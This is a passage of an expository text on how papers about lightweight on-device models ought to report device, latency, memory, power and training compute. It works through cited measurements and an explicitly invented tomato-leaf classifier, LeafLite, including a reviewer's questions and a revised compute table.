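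Naming the workstation makes a timing repeatable, but a workstation may be too easy a test. *Lightweight Vision Transformer Compression for On-Device Plant Disease Detection* (2026) starts from a 327 MB network and compresses it for use in fields. Even uncompressed, the network took only 7.18 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro laptop and 5.56 milliseconds on an RTX 4060. Nearly any image classifier would count as real-time on those machines. Zhang and colleagues handle this well, because they state that they have not yet measured their transformer-fault system on a named embedded device.

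Slowing down a workstation to imitate a small device doesn't reliably show how long a model will take on that device. *A comprehensive evaluation of lightweight deep learning models for tomato disease classification* restricted a desktop CPU to one thread, and the network MobilePlantViT took 69 milliseconds. On a Raspberry Pi 5 it took 252 milliseconds with one thread and 101 with four. VGG16 took 3.9 seconds on the desktop with four threads but 0.5 on the Pi, so something probably went wrong in the desktop test. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), which also used a restricted desktop, limits its conclusions to relative trends and makes no predictions for particular devices.

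Timings from the class of device a method is meant for are much better evidence. *AgriKD* (2026) reports 1.9 to 2.2 milliseconds per leaf image on a Jetson Orin Nano, which leaves a wide margin for slower boards of the same kind. The model also runs in a phone app, but the Jetson timing doesn't show how fast it runs there. *MelT* (2026), a paper on preparing sound for neural networks, used a laptop with the same chip as an iPhone 16 Pro because testers can't read the GPU's power use on the phone. It makes no claims about sustained speed, because phones and laptops get rid of heat differently.

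The margin matters because a similar device can have different limits. Shu (2026), in *Rank Portability Does Not Imply Feasibility Portability*, used published measurements of 10,000 small language-model designs on 13 devices. Shu picked the best design that met limits on latency and energy on an RTX 3080, then checked it against comparable limits on each of the other 12 devices. The designs' speed rankings were almost the same across devices, with correlations of 0.951 to 0.996, but the chosen designs exceeded the other device's limits in 33% to 100% of the settings tested, depending on the device. Picking the best design that passes tends to select one close to the limit, so a model that needs only half the allowed time would be safer.

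At the top of the scale, the test has to include everything the device does in use. Florez-Zela timed driver-monitoring networks on the intended type of board, but acknowledges that the times exclude capturing the image and finding the eyes in it. *Compact waste image classification with multi-student CNNs and edge-oriented model selection* reports about 1 second per image on a Raspberry Pi 3 B+, including the camera and the display. This supports the claim that the prototype can sort about one item per second. The paper gives no energy figure because its authors had no power meter and chose not to estimate energy use from the board's nominal power.

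### An invented case

LeafLite and all its numbers are invented. Its authors submit a paper with this claim and no other information about computing:

> LeafLite is a lightweight, real-time classifier of tomato leaf diseases that reaches 98.6% accuracy with only 0.9 million parameters.

A reviewer could send these questions:

1. Which device is LeafLite meant for, and how fast must it be to count as real-time?
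2. How long does one image take on that device, from receiving the frame to recording the result? Please give the median and the 95th percentile.
3. How much memory does the whole program use at its peak?
4. If the device runs on a battery or for long periods, how much power does it draw, and how fast is it once warm?
5. Does the 98.6% belong to the version you timed, and what kind of photographs did you test it on?
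6. How does LeafLite compare with an existing small network, such as MobileNetV3-Small, on the same device?
7. What hardware did you use for training, and how many GPU-hours did the final run and the whole project take?

The reviewer has good reason to doubt that a low parameter count means high speed. In the tomato study, MobilePlantViT has 0.82 million parameters and took 101 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, while MobileNetV3-Small has 1.53 million and took 9 milliseconds. If the authors drop "real-time" and make no claim about a device, they need to answer only the last three questions and can make the comparison on any named machine.

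They decide to keep the claim. LeafLite is meant for a Raspberry Pi 5 on a battery-powered cart that films plants in a greenhouse at 30 frames per second, so it has to process each frame within 33.3 milliseconds. They borrow a board and time the original 32-bit version. It is far too slow, so they also try an 8-bit version.

| Stage | 32-bit, average (ms) | 8-bit, average (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Read and decode the frame | 6 | 6 |
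| Resize it and rescale the pixel values | 5 | 5 |
| Run the network | 68 | 30 |
| Record the result | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 80 | 42 |

The 8-bit network alone takes 30 milliseconds per frame, so a paper that timed only the network would have reported real-time speed. But the whole program takes 42 milliseconds and processes about 24 frames per second. Decoding the next frame while the network runs would help little, because the network already uses all four processor cores.

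The authors then set the camera to 15 frames per second, which allows 66.7 milliseconds per frame. They put the board in its closed case, without a fan, and run it for an hour at 30 °C. The median latency rises from 42 milliseconds in the first minute to 49 milliseconds in the last ten minutes. A meter between the battery and the board shows an average of 7.5 watts, or 7.5 / 15 = 0.5 joules per frame. A 50 watt-hour battery should therefore last 50 / 7.5 = 6.7 hours.

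The repaired compute statement fits in one table:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Target device | Raspberry Pi 5 with 4 GB, closed case, no fan, 30 °C |
| Software | Raspberry Pi OS (Debian 13), ONNX Runtime 1.22, four CPU threads |
| Model | 0.9 million parameters, 0.6 billion multiply-adds, 8-bit numbers, 1.1 MB file |
| Input | 224 × 224 pixels, batch size 1, 15 frames per second |
| Accuracy | 98.1% on laboratory photographs (98.6% for the 32-bit version) |
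| Latency, frame received to result recorded | Median 49 ms, 95th percentile 57 ms, 99th percentile 62 ms (last 10 minutes of a one-hour run) |
| Late frames | 0.3% of 54,000 |
| Peak memory | 121 MB |
| Power, including the camera | 7.5 W running, 3.6 W idle |
| Battery life | 6.7 hours from 50 watt-hours (calculated, not tested) |
| Baseline | MobileNetV3-Small, 8-bit: 96.9% accuracy, 20 ms per frame on a cool board (LeafLite: 42 ms) |
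| Training | One RTX 4090 with 24 GB; 1 GPU-hour for the final run |
| Whole project | 28 GPU-hours: 1 for the final run, 4 for repeats, 20 for the search for settings, 3 for failed runs |
| Code | Model, settings and timing script in a public repository |

The authors reword their claim to match:

> LeafLite identifies tomato diseases in laboratory photographs with 98.1% accuracy. On a Raspberry Pi 5, it uses 121 MB of memory and is fast enough for a camera running at 15 frames per second, but not at 30.

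The program doesn't meet the authors' own standard for "real-time", so they replace the term with a frame rate. The cart may not need 30 frames per second, because at half a meter per second it moves only about 3 centimeters between frames at 15 frames per second. Readers who do need 30 can see from the baseline that MobileNetV3-Small is worth trying, though it is 1.2 percentage points less accurate. The program is "lightweight" for a single-board computer, where it uses about 3% of the memory, but the authors have no evidence that it is lightweight for microcontrollers.

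They also can't yet claim that LeafLite works in a greenhouse, even on a faster board, because its accuracy figure comes from laboratory photographs. The accuracy of Ho-Lam and Nguyen's network fell from 98.88% on such photographs to 13.10% on pictures taken in natural surroundings.

### When a published paper lacks the data

The easiest step is to ask the authors for the device, the batch size, and what the timing included. They often still have this information, just as most of the volunteers in Hao and colleagues' survey still had their GPU-hours.

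The next option is to run the code on one's own device. Keravnos and colleagues found public code for 14 of the 21 video-detection studies. If the model runs fast enough, the question is settled for that device. A slow result is less conclusive, because the inference software may be the cause. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* cites tests of ResNet-152 on a Jetson AGX Orin in which latency ranged from 2.3 milliseconds with TensorRT to 285 milliseconds with ONNX Runtime. It makes sense to try a second inference program before rejecting the model.

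A reader without the code can still calculate a minimum running time and memory use. A Raspberry Pi 5 can do at most about 150 billion operations per second. VGG16 needs 15.47 billion multiply-adds per image, or about 31 billion operations, which take at least 0.2 seconds. Its 134.3 million parameters take up at least 537 MB at four bytes each. In the tomato study, VGG16 took 0.52 seconds and 662 MB with four threads. The calculation would have ruled out VGG16 for 30 frames per second without a test, even if a library had halved the operations.

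The same calculation gives MobilePlantViT a minimum of 8 milliseconds and 3.3 MB, but the study measured 101 milliseconds and 130 MB. A low minimum therefore doesn't mean that the measured values will be low.

The calculated counts are usually accurate enough for such estimates. *Pagoda* (2025) compared them with measurements on NVIDIA's edge hardware. Memory traffic was within 10% for all five networks tested, and operations were within 15% for four of them. The exception was MobileNet, because the software processes channels in blocks of 64 or 128 and does unnecessary work when a layer doesn't fill them. This extra work only lengthens the actual running time, so the calculated time is still a valid minimum.

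For language models, memory bandwidth alone often determines whether a device is fast enough. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes, so it fits on a Raspberry Pi 5 with 8 gigabytes of memory. But at a memory bandwidth of 17 gigabytes per second, it needs at least 4 / 17 = 0.24 seconds per token. Someone who needs ten tokens per second can rule out running it on this device without downloading the model.
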